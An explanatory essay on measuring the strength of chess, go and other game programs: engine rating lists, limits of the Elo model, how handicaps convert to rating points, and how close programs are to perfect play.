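Time odds also have a limit that piece odds don't. An engine has to search at least one position, and a strong network can already pick a good move from that one. In Meloni's tests, Leela's rating was above 2,200 when it searched one position and around 3,000 when it searched 100, so it would have been even with the best human at some number in between. If a network could beat the best human by searching only one position, there would be no thinking time left to take away, and the match would need a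 different kind of handicap.

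## What does a rating far above the best human's mean?

A chess engine rated 3,600 beats other engines by roughly the margins that the Elo formula predicts, but its rating is a much poorer guide to how it would score against a person. The best human players are rated about 2,850, and very few games between people and engines connect the two ratings. The 750-point gap is a sum of many smaller gaps between engines, and the sum is correct only if the formula's assumptions about strength hold.

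Taken literally, a rating 750 points above the best human's would give that human an expected score of 1.3%, or two or three draws in 100 games. Nobody seems to have arranged a match long enough to check this.

### Pools and anchors

Engines get their ratings from pools in which programs play almost exclusively against other programs. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so whoever keeps a rating list has to choose an anchor, which sets the level of all the other ratings.

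The oldest of today's lists belongs to the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) and dates from the 1980s. People could still compete with chess computers then, so the list's keepers could try to match human ratings. They repeatedly found that their numbers were too high. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions of the whole list between 1985 and 1989 and another of 100 points in 2000, about 280 points in total. Lowering every rating by the same amount corrects the level of a list but leaves the gaps between programs unchanged. If those gaps are too wide, the list will match human ratings at one level and be wrong at the others.

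Two other large lists, CCRL and CEGT, started in 2005, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL's volunteers test engines at several speeds and in several variants of chess. By May 2026 the CCRL (2026) blitz list contained nearly two million games by 2,782 programs. The German tester Pohl (2026) runs a smaller list, for which each engine plays 3,000 long games against the latest official Stockfish.

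| List | Date | Top engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | May 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3610 |
| CCRL, blitz | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| Pohl | November 2026 | Stockfish, development version | 3914 |
| CCRL, Fischer Random | September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 |

*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports the SSDF figure as the list's first rating above 3600. The figures for Fischer Random and Chess324, a variant that shuffles fewer pieces, come from Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

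Two CCRL lists show how little the level of a rating means. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points in Fischer Random and 3829 in Chess324, while Komodo Dragon has 3998 and 3734. Stockfish leads by 95 points on both lists, but both engines are rated 264 points higher in Fischer Random. Most of the other engines on both lists are rated 264 to 286 points higher there too. The two pools have different zero points, so the higher rating doesn't mean that Stockfish plays 264 points better in Fischer Random.

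Pohl sets Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and writes that "there are no human or 'realistic' Elo numbers" in engine chess. He calls his points "Celo", for computer Elo, so that nobody confuses them with human ratings. Banks advises readers to look at several rating lists to see where an engine stands relative to others.

### Is an engine point worth a human point?

Even a well-chosen anchor is not enough if rating lists use points of different sizes. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, notes that CCRL and CEGT roughly agree on engines near 3,500. But for engines about as strong as a good amateur, CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher, so the gap between a good amateur and the best engine is smaller on CCRL by the same amount. Kaufman attributes this to the two programs that calculate the ratings, BayesElo and Ordo. So part of any large rating gap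 depends on the choice of software.

Matches with people suggest that engine lists exaggerate differences. Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a discussion from about 2016, uses the rule of thumb

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840.

The two scales then agree at 2,800, and each CCRL point above that adds only 0.7 of a FIDE point. A CCRL rating of 3,600 becomes 3,360 on the FIDE scale, which would raise the best human's expected score from 1.3% to 5%.

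Kaufman says in the same discussion that he recommended a factor of 0.75 a quarter-century earlier. His evidence is that Komodo was about 300 points stronger than Rybka on the engine lists, but did only about 200 points better in handicap matches against grandmasters. Those matches were short, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Kaufman's explanation is that engine testers start games from randomly chosen openings, while a person facing a stronger opponent can steer for a draw, so an engine's result against people depends on its opening book. Joel Benjamin, then rated near 2600, once played eight games against Rybka, all with White. Kaufman had prepared a book that avoided easy draws, and Benjamin managed only two. That result gives Rybka a performance rating of nearly 3000, with a standard error of more than 100 points. Kaufman thinks an ordinary book might have allowed Benjamin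 several more draws.

Engine ratings may also be too low relative to human ones. *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019) argues that an engine with 2800 CCRL points is stronger than a person rated 2800. If so, converting the best engines' ratings to the human scale would raise them because of the higher starting point, but lower them because each engine point is worth less than a human one. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

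Letting engines play on a public server may not solve the problem. Computer Chess Index (2026), another engine list, tries this by running some of its engines on Lichess. A gap of 182 points on its own list corresponds to about 100 on Lichess, but its keeper doesn't consider the scales directly comparable because conditions on the server are different. Bots on Lichess can also play each other, so a bot's rating there may be a poor measure of its results against people.

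### When gaps don't add up

If A scores 76% against B, the odds are 3.16 to 1 in A's favor. If B also scores 76% against C, the Elo formula multiplies the two odds to get 10 to 1 and predicts that A will score 91% against C, but nothing in the rules of chess or any other game guarantees this.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that the assumption can fail even when the players have a consistent ranking. In their example, A beats both B and C with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so A ranks first, B second and C third.

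If all three pairs play equally often, fitted Elo ratings rank the players by their total scores. A's expected total from one game against each opponent is 2γ, and B's is (1 − γ) + δ. B therefore gets a higher rating than A whenever

δ > 3γ − 1.

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. In one game against each opponent, A scores an average total of 1.10 points and B scores 1.40. The Elo system then puts B about 77 points above A and predicts that A will score 39% against B, although A scores 55%. More games would not help, because no set of three ratings can reproduce these results.

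Bertrand and colleagues solve this by giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The odds that player i beats player j become

exp(v_i·v_j·(u_i − u_j)).

A consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player has more upsets in both directions. If everyone has the same v, the model reduces to ordinary Elo.

This model offers one way to understand the factor of 0.7. If all engines have v = 1 and people have v = 0.7, two engines that are 300 points apart in games against each other would be only 210 points apart against the same person, which is close to what Kaufman saw with Rybka and Komodo. This is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have fitted the model to games between people and engines.

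Bertrand and colleagues tested the model on many sets of results, most of them from programs playing a wide range of games. They hid 20% of the pairings in each set and predicted their results from the rest. On average, the model predicted better than Elo did. The improvement was largest in games such as Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces between several battlefields and no division is best against all others.

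They also analysed 4.7 million Lichess games among more than 40,000 strong players. Once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was a consistent ranking. In the video game StarCraft II, the pattern was less clear, even for pairs with over 200 meetings. The Lichess result is reassuring for chess ratings, but it comes from people rated above 2200 playing one another, so it doesn't show whether rating gaps still add up between a grandmaster and an engine hundreds of points stronger.

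### Cycles and the choice of opponents

Some games have no consistent ranking. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so the Elo system gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an extended rating that supplements each player's Elo with extra numbers to account for such cycles.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that cycles occur in practice. It cites a 2020 study by Czarnecki and colleagues, who found that large parts of the space of possible strategies in real games are "extremely non-transitive". Other researchers have found cycles among go programs and among human chess players. These findings are compatible with the Lichess result, because a game can have one dominant ranking and still contain smaller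 cycles.

When results form a cycle, ratings depend on who plays whom. For example, A might score 76% against B, B 76% against C, and C 76% against A.

| Pairs that play | A's rating relative to C |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | +400 |
| A–C only | −200 |
| All three, equally often | 0 |

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that this happens in general. For any fixed schedule that connects all the players, exactly one set of ratings makes the expected change zero. But unless the true gaps add up exactly, a different schedule can produce a different set. When the pairings form a chain, the rating gap between its ends is the sum of the gaps along it.

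Engine lists are close to being chains. On CCRL's Fischer Random list, each of the top 55 engines played opponents whose average rating was within 130 points of its own. At that distance, getting from 4,100 down to 2,850 takes about ten steps. Random errors are a minor problem because they partly cancel and each link contains thousands of games. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if every gap is 30% wider than it would be in games against people, the total is also 30% too wide.

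Near-copies of one player can distort ratings too. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, Elo ratings predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many games against B outweigh the direct games between A and C. This can affect engine lists, which often include several versions of the same program.

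When a developer rates a program only against its own earlier versions, its rating depends entirely on adding up the gains from one version to the next. If each of twenty new versions scores 55% against the one before, each gains about 35 points, for a total of about 700. That total implies that the newest version would score 98% against the oldest. If it would score only 90%, the true gap is about 380 points. The other 320 would be rating inflation, which Lichess defines as a rise in ratings without a matching rise in skill.

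Self-play could plausibly inflate ratings, because a program that trains against its latest version can learn to exploit that version's habits and forget how to beat others. Bertrand and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, found that self-play caused forgetting, so they made the program practise against a league of past players. How much self-play inflates chess or go ratings is unknown. A simple check would be to play the newest version directly against much older ones and against programs by other developers.

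### Draws at the top

While chains may stretch the scale, draws compress it. A contributor to *The Stockfish ELO problem* mentions a Stockfish test run in which 91.7% of the games were drawn. If a fraction D of the games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others, its score is 1 − D/2. Its rating lead can therefore be at most

400·log10((2 − D)/D).

For D = 0.917, an engine that never loses a game would still appear only 29 points better than its opponent.

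An anonymous contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on Lichess, estimates that with three minutes a move, Stockfish would have to play an engine more than 200 points below it to win even occasionally from a balanced opening. The same person says Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their regression tests in June 2023 because so few games were decisive.

Testers therefore prefer openings that favour one side, like those in the matches between Stockfish 17 and 14. From such an opening, the stronger engine can win with the better side and draw with the worse one. Pohl uses such openings, and in 27,000 games White won 9,835, Black won 40 and the rest were drawn.

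Unbalanced openings make the measurements useful again. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 16 scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19, which puts it 94 rating points behind. But the gap depends on how unbalanced the openings are. In the longer games between Stockfish 17 and 14, unbalanced openings more than doubled the lead, and readers can't tell from a rating difference alone which kind of opening produced it.

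People play from the normal starting position, where a draw is much easier to reach than from an unbalanced opening. One engine's lead over another, measured from unbalanced openings, therefore doesn't show how much difference a grandmaster would notice between them.

### A ladder shared by people and programs

All these problems are smaller when the program plays in the same pool as people. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's general, seeing only their own squares and those next to them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors and had it play on the game's public ladder for two months.

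The program won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and was first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two highest-rated humans directly, though some of those games were played after the two months ended.

| Opponent | Result | Program's lead in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 180 | 25 |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 100 | 51 |

The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever. Both leads come from direct games, so neither is inferred through a chain of results against other players. They are also small enough to measure well in games without a handicap.

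Straka and colleagues then merged known duplicate accounts and recalculated everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games played in the two months. In the Elo system, a constant K controls how far one game can move a rating, so a larger K makes the rating depend more on recent games. To see how stable the program's lead was, they resampled whole days of play 20,000 times and counted how often another player's rating was at least as high as the program's.

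| K | Games a rating mainly reflects | Program's lead | Chance that another player is at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | About 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | About 10 | 156 | 25% |

The lead is similar in each case, but its certainty differs greatly. With K = 40, any of 14,613 other players can reach the top with a short run of wins, so the 25% mostly reflects noisy ratings. OpenSkill, a different rating system, gave the program a 98–99% chance of being better than all players with at least 100 games. That chance fell to 65–72% under the assumption that a player's rating becomes less certain during breaks.

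The direct results are the best reason to call the program superhuman. They leave little doubt that it is stronger than Mithraaaa and somewhat more doubt that it is stronger than shimatetsu, since an equal player would win 32 or more of 50 games about 3% of the time. The ladder leads of 137 to 156 points fall between the two direct estimates, which is evidence that ratings on this ladder are roughly additive. No chess engine list has a similar check for the best human.

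"Superhuman" here means a modest lead, with the best human still winning about one game in four. Part of that lead may come from speed, because players have half a second per turn and the program needs about 32 milliseconds to choose a move.

Even on a shared ladder, measuring a program's strength gets harder once it passes everyone else. The two best humans reached a rating of 109 on the site's scale. Straka and colleagues estimate from the program's results against people that it would break even with an opponent rated 132. When they use only games against opponents rated 90 or more, the estimate is 123, with an interval from 108 to 217. A much stronger version would win nearly every game, so the ladder could give only a lower bound on its rating.

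### Rating the moves instead of the results

Another approach estimates a player's rating from their moves alone. A strong engine evaluates each position in the player's games and records how much worse each move is than the engine's own choice. If the average loss per move falls steadily as human ratings rise, a tester can convert a player's average loss into a rating. Kenneth Regan and Diogo Ferreira have each developed methods of this kind, which can compare players who never met, including a person and a program.

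In the discussion with Laskos and Kaufman, a forum member called nimh used the quality of moves to link the CCRL and FIDE scales. There were too few games between equal players rated below 1700 or above 2800, so nimh had to extrapolate outside that range. The results show how risky this is, since one version of nimh's table converts a CCRL rating of 1500 into a FIDE rating of 2080 and another converts it into 624.

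The second version converts CCRL ratings of 3,500 and 3,600 into ratings of 3,118 and 3,130 against people. A 100-point gap between top engines would then be worth only 12 points against people, which Kaufman calls "clearly absurd". The best human would also be expected to score about 17% against an engine rated 3,600 by CCRL. Laskos tested the fit and concluded that there were too few data points to support any extrapolation.

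The choice of judge may have contributed to this flattening. Suppose a player finds a move that is a tenth of a pawn better than the judge's choice, but the judge underestimates it by three tenths. The judge then records an error of two tenths. A perfect player would accumulate many such errors, while the judge would get a perfect score for its own moves. As players approach the judge's level, their measured errors stop falling, so the best engines look more alike than they are. An engine that resembles the judge may even look better than a stronger one that doesn't.

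This matters little for human games, because the engine judging the moves can be far stronger than the players. But Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, note that even the best engines can't determine the optimal move in most positions. Their study used two engines to analyse more than 100,000 moves by professionals. One engine was about as strong as the players, and a much stronger one evaluated the moves of both the players and the weaker engine.

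They found that players who depart from the weaker engine's choice don't necessarily play worse. Players departed from it more often when they moved quickly, yet these fast decisions were associated with better performance. How often someone agrees with an engine is therefore a poor measure of how much their moves lose. For the same reason, we should be cautious about judging Shin Jin-seo's play by the 37.5% of his moves that match AI recommendations.

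Move quality also depends on the positions a player faces. Someone who exchanges pieces early will face easier decisions and make fewer errors, without necessarily being stronger. Scoring moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly also penalises the risky moves that make Leela so effective at odds.

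## Do stones, pieces, time and rating points convert into one another?

Stones, pieces, time and rating points convert into one another only within narrow limits. A rating gap predicts the right handicap fairly well when the players are of similar strength, belong to the same rating pool and play at the same speed. But a stone or a pawn is worth several times as many rating points to strong players as to beginners, and the handicap one program can give another is a poor guide to the handicap it can give a person.

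### Stones between versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind measured the same go programs in both ways. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives Elo ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, is rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, is rated 3,739. Master, which won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, is rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, is rated 5,185. A chart from DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1,900.

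According to Okun (2017), *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver told a conference in China in May 2017 that three successive versions of the program could give the version before them four, three and three stones, respectively.

| Stronger program | Weaker program | Rating gap | Stones | Points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | about 1,240 | 4 | 310 |
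| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 3 | 198 |
| Master | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 3 | 373 |

So three stones corresponded to a gap of 595 points in one case and 1,119 in the other. Adjusting for komi doesn't remove the discrepancy. According to pookpooi, in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, White kept the 7.5-point komi in the four-stone games but not in the three-stone games. Four stones with komi are worth three full moves, and three stones without komi are worth two and a half. The table's last column then becomes roughly 410, 240 and 450 points per full move.

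The stones may not have been break-even handicaps. pookpooi relays a report that AlphaGo Lee "beat" AlphaGo Fan at three stones, which could mean it won 55% of the games or 95%. If the stronger program was still winning most games, it could have given more stones, and each stone was worth fewer rating points. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle (2021) calculates from DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper that four stones with komi raised the ratings of older programs by only about 460 to 560 points. By that estimate, AlphaGo Fan was still hundreds of points ahead of Crazy Stone after giving it four stones.

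Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those matches tie the lower part of the scale to human players, but the part above AlphaGo Lee rests on games between programs, so the same bias could still affect it.

### What the AlphaGo figures predict for a professional

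Lee Sedol's 1–4 loss to AlphaGo implies a gap of about 240 Elo points, which would put him near 3,500 on DeepMind's scale and Master about 1,360 points above him. Converting that lead into a handicap requires the Elo value of a full move at this level. Labelle lists 226 Elo points for strong amateurs on the go server KGS and derives about 302 for professionals from komi statistics. One point of komi changes Black's winning chances by 3.1 percentage points, or about 22 Elo points, and a move is worth about 14 points on the board.

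| Points per full move | Source | Predicted handicap for Lee Sedol, in full moves |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | Strong amateurs | 6 |
| 302 | Professionals' komi statistics | 4½ |
| 450 | Master against AlphaGo Lee | 3 |

Shin Jin-seo won with a handicap of two stones and no komi, which is worth one and a half moves. He may well be stronger than Lee Sedol was in 2016. But even if he plays as well as AlphaGo Lee did, the same method predicts he would need a handicap of two and a half to five moves against Master, and KataGo is probably stronger than Master was.

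Silver had warned the conference that the stones between versions would not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals suggested this might be because AlphaGo played slackly when ahead, which had let Ke Jie finish within half a point the day before. A version of AlphaGo that receives three stones starts far ahead, so it may give its opponent many chances to catch up. The same stones would be worth more to a person, who would try to keep the lead.

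This explains why professionals might need fewer stones than AlphaGo Lee, but not why the rating gap implies even more stones than DeepMind's own tests did. Self-play probably inflated that gap somewhat. At 226 to 302 points a move, one and a half moves come to about 340 to 450 points, a third or less of the gap between Master and Lee Sedol. We can't tell from Master's 60 straight wins which figure is closer, because they show only that it was probably at least 515 points better than its average opponent. The terms of the 2026 match also favoured Shin, so KataGo's true lead is probably more than 450 points.

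### Why a stone is worth more to strong players

Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan for the best amateurs. One rank corresponds to about one handicap stone. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), a paper on a version of go without turns, points out that this gives a difference in go ranks a precise meaning that a difference in chess ratings lacks.

The European Go Federation builds its ratings on this idea and sets one rank equal to 100 of its own points. A player's chance of beating someone one rank higher is not the same at every level, however. In the federation's older system, which the European Go Database describes, it falls from 37.8% for a 20 kyu to 19.3% for a 7 dan. A commission later studied 20 years of results and proposed a steeper formula. EGF's *Rating System Commission* (2020) gives the probability that a player rated r₁ beats one rated r₂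 as

P = 1/(1 + exp(B(r₂) − B(r₁))), where B(r) = −6·ln(3200 − r).

Both versions can be converted into ordinary Elo points per stone.

| Weaker player's rank | Chance against one rank higher, older system | Elo points per stone, older system | Elo points per stone, 2020 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 | 34 |
| 10 kyu | 33.9% | 116 | 51 |
| 1 dan | 26.9% | 174 | 99 |
| 5 dan | 22.3% | 217 | 161 |
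| 7 dan | 19.3% | 248 | 233 |

The federation changed its formula in April 2021, according to the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. A contributor to *Expected winrates based on Glicko2 ratings* calculates that a 15 kyu should beat a 16 kyu 56% of the time, which makes a stone worth 42 points at this level, close to the proposal. Inaccurate ranks may partly explain the low value among weak players. Labelle notes that if many players are stronger or weaker than their rank, their results will look more random than they should.

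The main reason is that strong players are more consistent. Suppose one rank is worth 14 points on the board and the final margin has a standard deviation of s points. The older system's percentages imply that s is about 45 for a 20 kyu and 16 for a 7 dan. Beginners gain and lose whole groups of stones, so 14 points seldom decide their games. If s were only 7 for two very consistent programs, one stone would be worth about 650 Elo points.

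Handicap stones also differ in value from one another. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (2016) compares human games played just below and just above the skill differences at which the handicap rises by one stone. Going from no komi to two stones cut White's chance of winning by 30 to 45 percentage points, and the third stone cut it by another 20 to 30. If each drop is centred on 50%, the first is equivalent to about 215 to 340 Elo points and the second to about 140 to 215. The estimates for the fourth stone come from a small sample and range from 20 to 50 percentage points.

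### Pawns in rating points

Chess shows the same pattern. Labelle fitted a curve to odds matches between people and between people and computers:

Elo points per pawn = 26.59·exp(rating/1020).

This gives 116 points at a rating of 1500, 230 at 2200 and 414 at 2800. Slower games probably add to the effect. Lichess converts engine evaluations into winning chances using games played by its 2300-rated players. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* argues that this conversion underestimates how often a grandmaster in a classical game wins from the same advantage.

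The best figures for engines come from Kaufman's *Some handicap results and conclusions*. He had Komodo play about 400 games against itself at each of five handicaps, with ten minutes per side plus three seconds a move and no contempt. He also recorded Komodo's evaluation of each starting position, in pawns, and multiplied it by 440.

| Handicap | Rating points in self-play | Evaluation × 440 |
|---|---|---|
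| White starts without the f-pawn | 390 | 440 |
| White has a rook less, Black a knight less | 619 | 598 |
| Black starts without the f-pawn | 668 | 638 |
| White starts without the c- and f-pawns | 831 | 779 |
| Black starts without the f-pawn and White gets an extra move | 931 | 1,012 |

For one engine at one speed, pieces convert into rating points quite well. A single multiplier reproduces all five results to within about 80 points, and giving up two pawns loses roughly twice as many rating points as giving up one. Laskos cautioned that 400 games are too few for the largest handicaps.

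These points are harder to use for people. Komodo evaluated the loss of a knight at 3.32 pawns, or 1,461 points. In real knight-odds matches it had performed in the low 1900s on the FIDE scale, so Kaufman added the two and got about 3,400 for its strength in even games. That seemed reasonable at the time, though Laskos preferred 3,300. But Kaufman now estimates that Leela, giving knight odds in 45+30 games, would break even against an opponent rated about 2,700. The same addition would give Leela a rating above 4,100. Leela isn't 700 points stronger than Komodo was in even games. Most of the difference comes from skill at playing a piece down, which the conversion doesn't account for.

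Other tables give different values for the same handicaps. A contributor to Blass's thread *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* cites values from the chess software Aquarium of 500 rating points for two pawns, 800 for a knight and 1,250 for a rook. The values for two pawns and a knight are little more than half of Kaufman's.

### When an engine rated 3,141 needs a knight

In June 2020 the chess programmer Ed Schröder had Stockfish 11 play without a knight against engines with all their pieces. *Stockfish Handicap Matches* reports that Arasan 22, which CCRL rated at 3,141, scored 50% in 100 games at the fastest speed. Kaufman called it "really ridiculous" that an engine nearly 300 points above Magnus Carlsen could only break even with an extra piece.

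People do far better than engines for their ratings. Komodo's results imply that someone rated in the low 1900s could break even with it at knight odds, and Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, slightly outscored a version of Leela trained to play a knight down. The rating gap between Arasan and Komodo's break-even opponent is about 1,200 points and has several causes.

The choice of openings had the largest effect in Schröder's tests. When he switched from randomly generated opening positions to positions based on openings from CCRL games, Arasan's score at the same speed rose from 56.5% to 86.5%, a gain of 277 rating points. Fruit 2.1, a much weaker engine, went from 13.5% to 69.5%. Kaufman estimated that the new positions were about a pawn harder for Stockfish, even though the nominal handicap was still one knight.

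Speed also mattered, because more time gives the side with the extra piece a better chance to use it. With the original openings, Arasan's score rose from 50% to 62.5% as the thinking time for both sides doubled three times. The trend is uncertain with only 100 games at each speed, but four of the five engines that played at every speed scored more at the slowest than at the fastest.

The playing style of the side receiving the knight also matters. Kaufman weakened Stockfish until it was level with Arasan 14 in even games, 136–135. Komodo 14 then gave each a knight. It beat Arasan 14 by 146 points but lost to the weakened Stockfish by 40. Two opponents that were equal in even games thus differed by 186 points when given a knight. Kaufman had set Stockfish to seek exchanges, and its weakened version made many small errors but no huge blunders. He thinks this makes it a better stand-in for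 a grandmaster than an ordinary engine with the right rating.

Engines also differ in how well they give odds. In tests from 2019, Stockfish 10 lost to Arasan 18 by 57 rating points at knight odds, and Komodo lost by 71. Stockfish was 80 to 110 points stronger than Komodo on the engine lists but did only 14 points better here, with an error of more than 30 on each result. Kaufman (2019), in *Why there is no interest in Computer with odds Vs Humans match?*, attributes the smaller gap to special code in Komodo for winning when one side has more material. He adds that engines have trouble giving weakened versions of themselves as large a handicap as the ratings suggest. If the same is true in go, it could help explain why Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee corresponded to only three stones.

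These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up. The rest of the 1,200 points probably comes from the longer time limits in the human games and from differences between engine and human rating scales. In the same discussion, Kaufman guessed that Komodo, giving knight odds, would be closely matched in rapid games with Chessmaster 9000, an old engine about as strong as the world's 20th-best player. But he added that Komodo might not be able to give those odds to the actual 20th-best player.

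### Which conversions are safe

A rating gap converts reliably into an expected score when the two players have similar ratings in the same pool. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of 87%, and Zero won their match 89–11. The ratings came from games at five seconds a move, while the match allowed each player two hours, so the prediction held despite a large difference in thinking time.

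Stones and ranks convert safely into each other among amateurs. *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (de Vos, 2020) finds that European ranks agree with handicap game results to within about one rank on average, although the database contains few such games. The number of Elo points per stone must vary with rank. The American Go Association uses a constant of about 270, which Labelle considers clearly too high for weak players.

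Converting pieces into time is much less reliable because it takes two steps, from pieces to rating points and from rating points to time, and each has its own error. Komodo lost 390 points by starting without its f-pawn. In the longer games between versions of Stockfish, doubling the time added 39 to 73 points, so making up for the pawn would take between 5 and 10 doublings, or 40 to 1,000 times as much thinking time. The best human is estimated to need either about 4,000 times the engine's thinking time or two to two and a half extra pawns to break even, which would make each pawn worth 30 to 60 times as much thinking time. That is near the low end of the range, but nobody has tested either estimate in a match.

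Combining handicaps doesn't avoid the problem. Kaufman once proposed giving a grandmaster 90+30 and Komodo 30+10, on top of a material handicap. He expected Komodo to play about as well as at its usual 45+15 and the grandmaster to play much better, so the material handicap would have to be smaller. How much smaller depends on how much the extra time helps that particular player, which engine games can't measure.

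## How far are the strongest programs from perfect play?

Nobody knows how far the strongest chess and go programs are from perfect play, because nobody has solved either game. Exact solutions exist only for some endings. In simple chess endings, Leela made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. KataGo missed about a quarter of a set of hard go problems. Averages like these can hide large weaknesses. In 2022, a program that loses to amateurs beat KataGo in 97% of games.

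Ratings and handicaps compare a program with another player, so the reference point moves whenever that player improves. Perfect play is a fixed reference point that doesn't depend on people.

### What it means to solve a game

In a game without luck or hidden information, every position has a value: a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, provided both sides play perfectly from there. If these count as 1, 0 and −1, the value of a position s is

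v(s) = max(−v(s′)),

where s′ runs over all the positions the player can move to. The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. A computer can start from finished games, whose values are obvious, and work backwards. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses these values to define an error as a move that worsens the result the player could have had.

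*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the value of the starting position but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves it from the start, and strongly solved if we know the value of every position.

A project that began in 1989 weakly solved checkers, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team worked backwards to find the values of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. The forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ of the game's about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because proving that a side can draw takes just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

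Marion Tinsley, the greatest human checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. The best human play in checkers was therefore probably already close to perfect, although a perfect opponent might have punished mistakes that Tinsley's human opponents missed.

Othello, in which players capture lines of each other's pieces by trapping them at both ends, is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that it is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa chose 2,587 positions that can arise after ten moves and whose values would together settle the game. To prove those values, the program solved 1.5 billion later positions, searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total.

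Takizawa's weak solution guarantees that the program never loses, but not that it wins when its opponent blunders. It may only draw such games, so in a tournament against weak players it could finish behind an imperfect program that exploits mistakes.

The same problem is worse in handicap games, because a program that starts far behind may have only losing moves, all with the same value. Perfect play therefore limits results against perfect opponents, but not the handicap a program can give a person.

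### Programs tested against exact solutions

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but databases called tablebases give the value of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess lets anyone look up these positions for free, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. When it searched 400 positions per move, Leela made 714 mistakes, or about one per 29,000 test positions. It made 47,586, or one in 435, when it chose moves with its network alone. An early version of the network with very little training made mistakes in 10% of test positions without search and 0.8% with it.

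These low rates don't apply to whole games. The test covered every won or drawn position in which a wrong move could change the result, and many of those are easy. The positions also had only four pieces, while a game starts with 32. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added endings with five pieces and had both engines play without search. Leela erred in 1.3% of won positions and 1.1% of drawn ones, while Stockfish, set to a nominal rating of 2850, erred in 1.5% and 1.7%. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's rates rose to between 3% and 4%.

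KataGo did less well in go. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses 22 endgame problems in which most of the board is settled and White can win by half a point with perfect play. A solver can find exact solutions to these problems by splitting the board into independent areas.

| Program | Test | Positions searched per move | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Chess endings, 3–4 pieces | 400 | 99.997% |
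| KataGo | Easier go endings | 100 | 98.3% |
| KataGo | 22 hard go problems | 100 | 73.6% |

Small error rates add up over a game. A player who gets 98.3% of moves right keeps a win through six difficult moves only about 90% of the time. When KataGo played the easier endings against the solver, searching 500 positions per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

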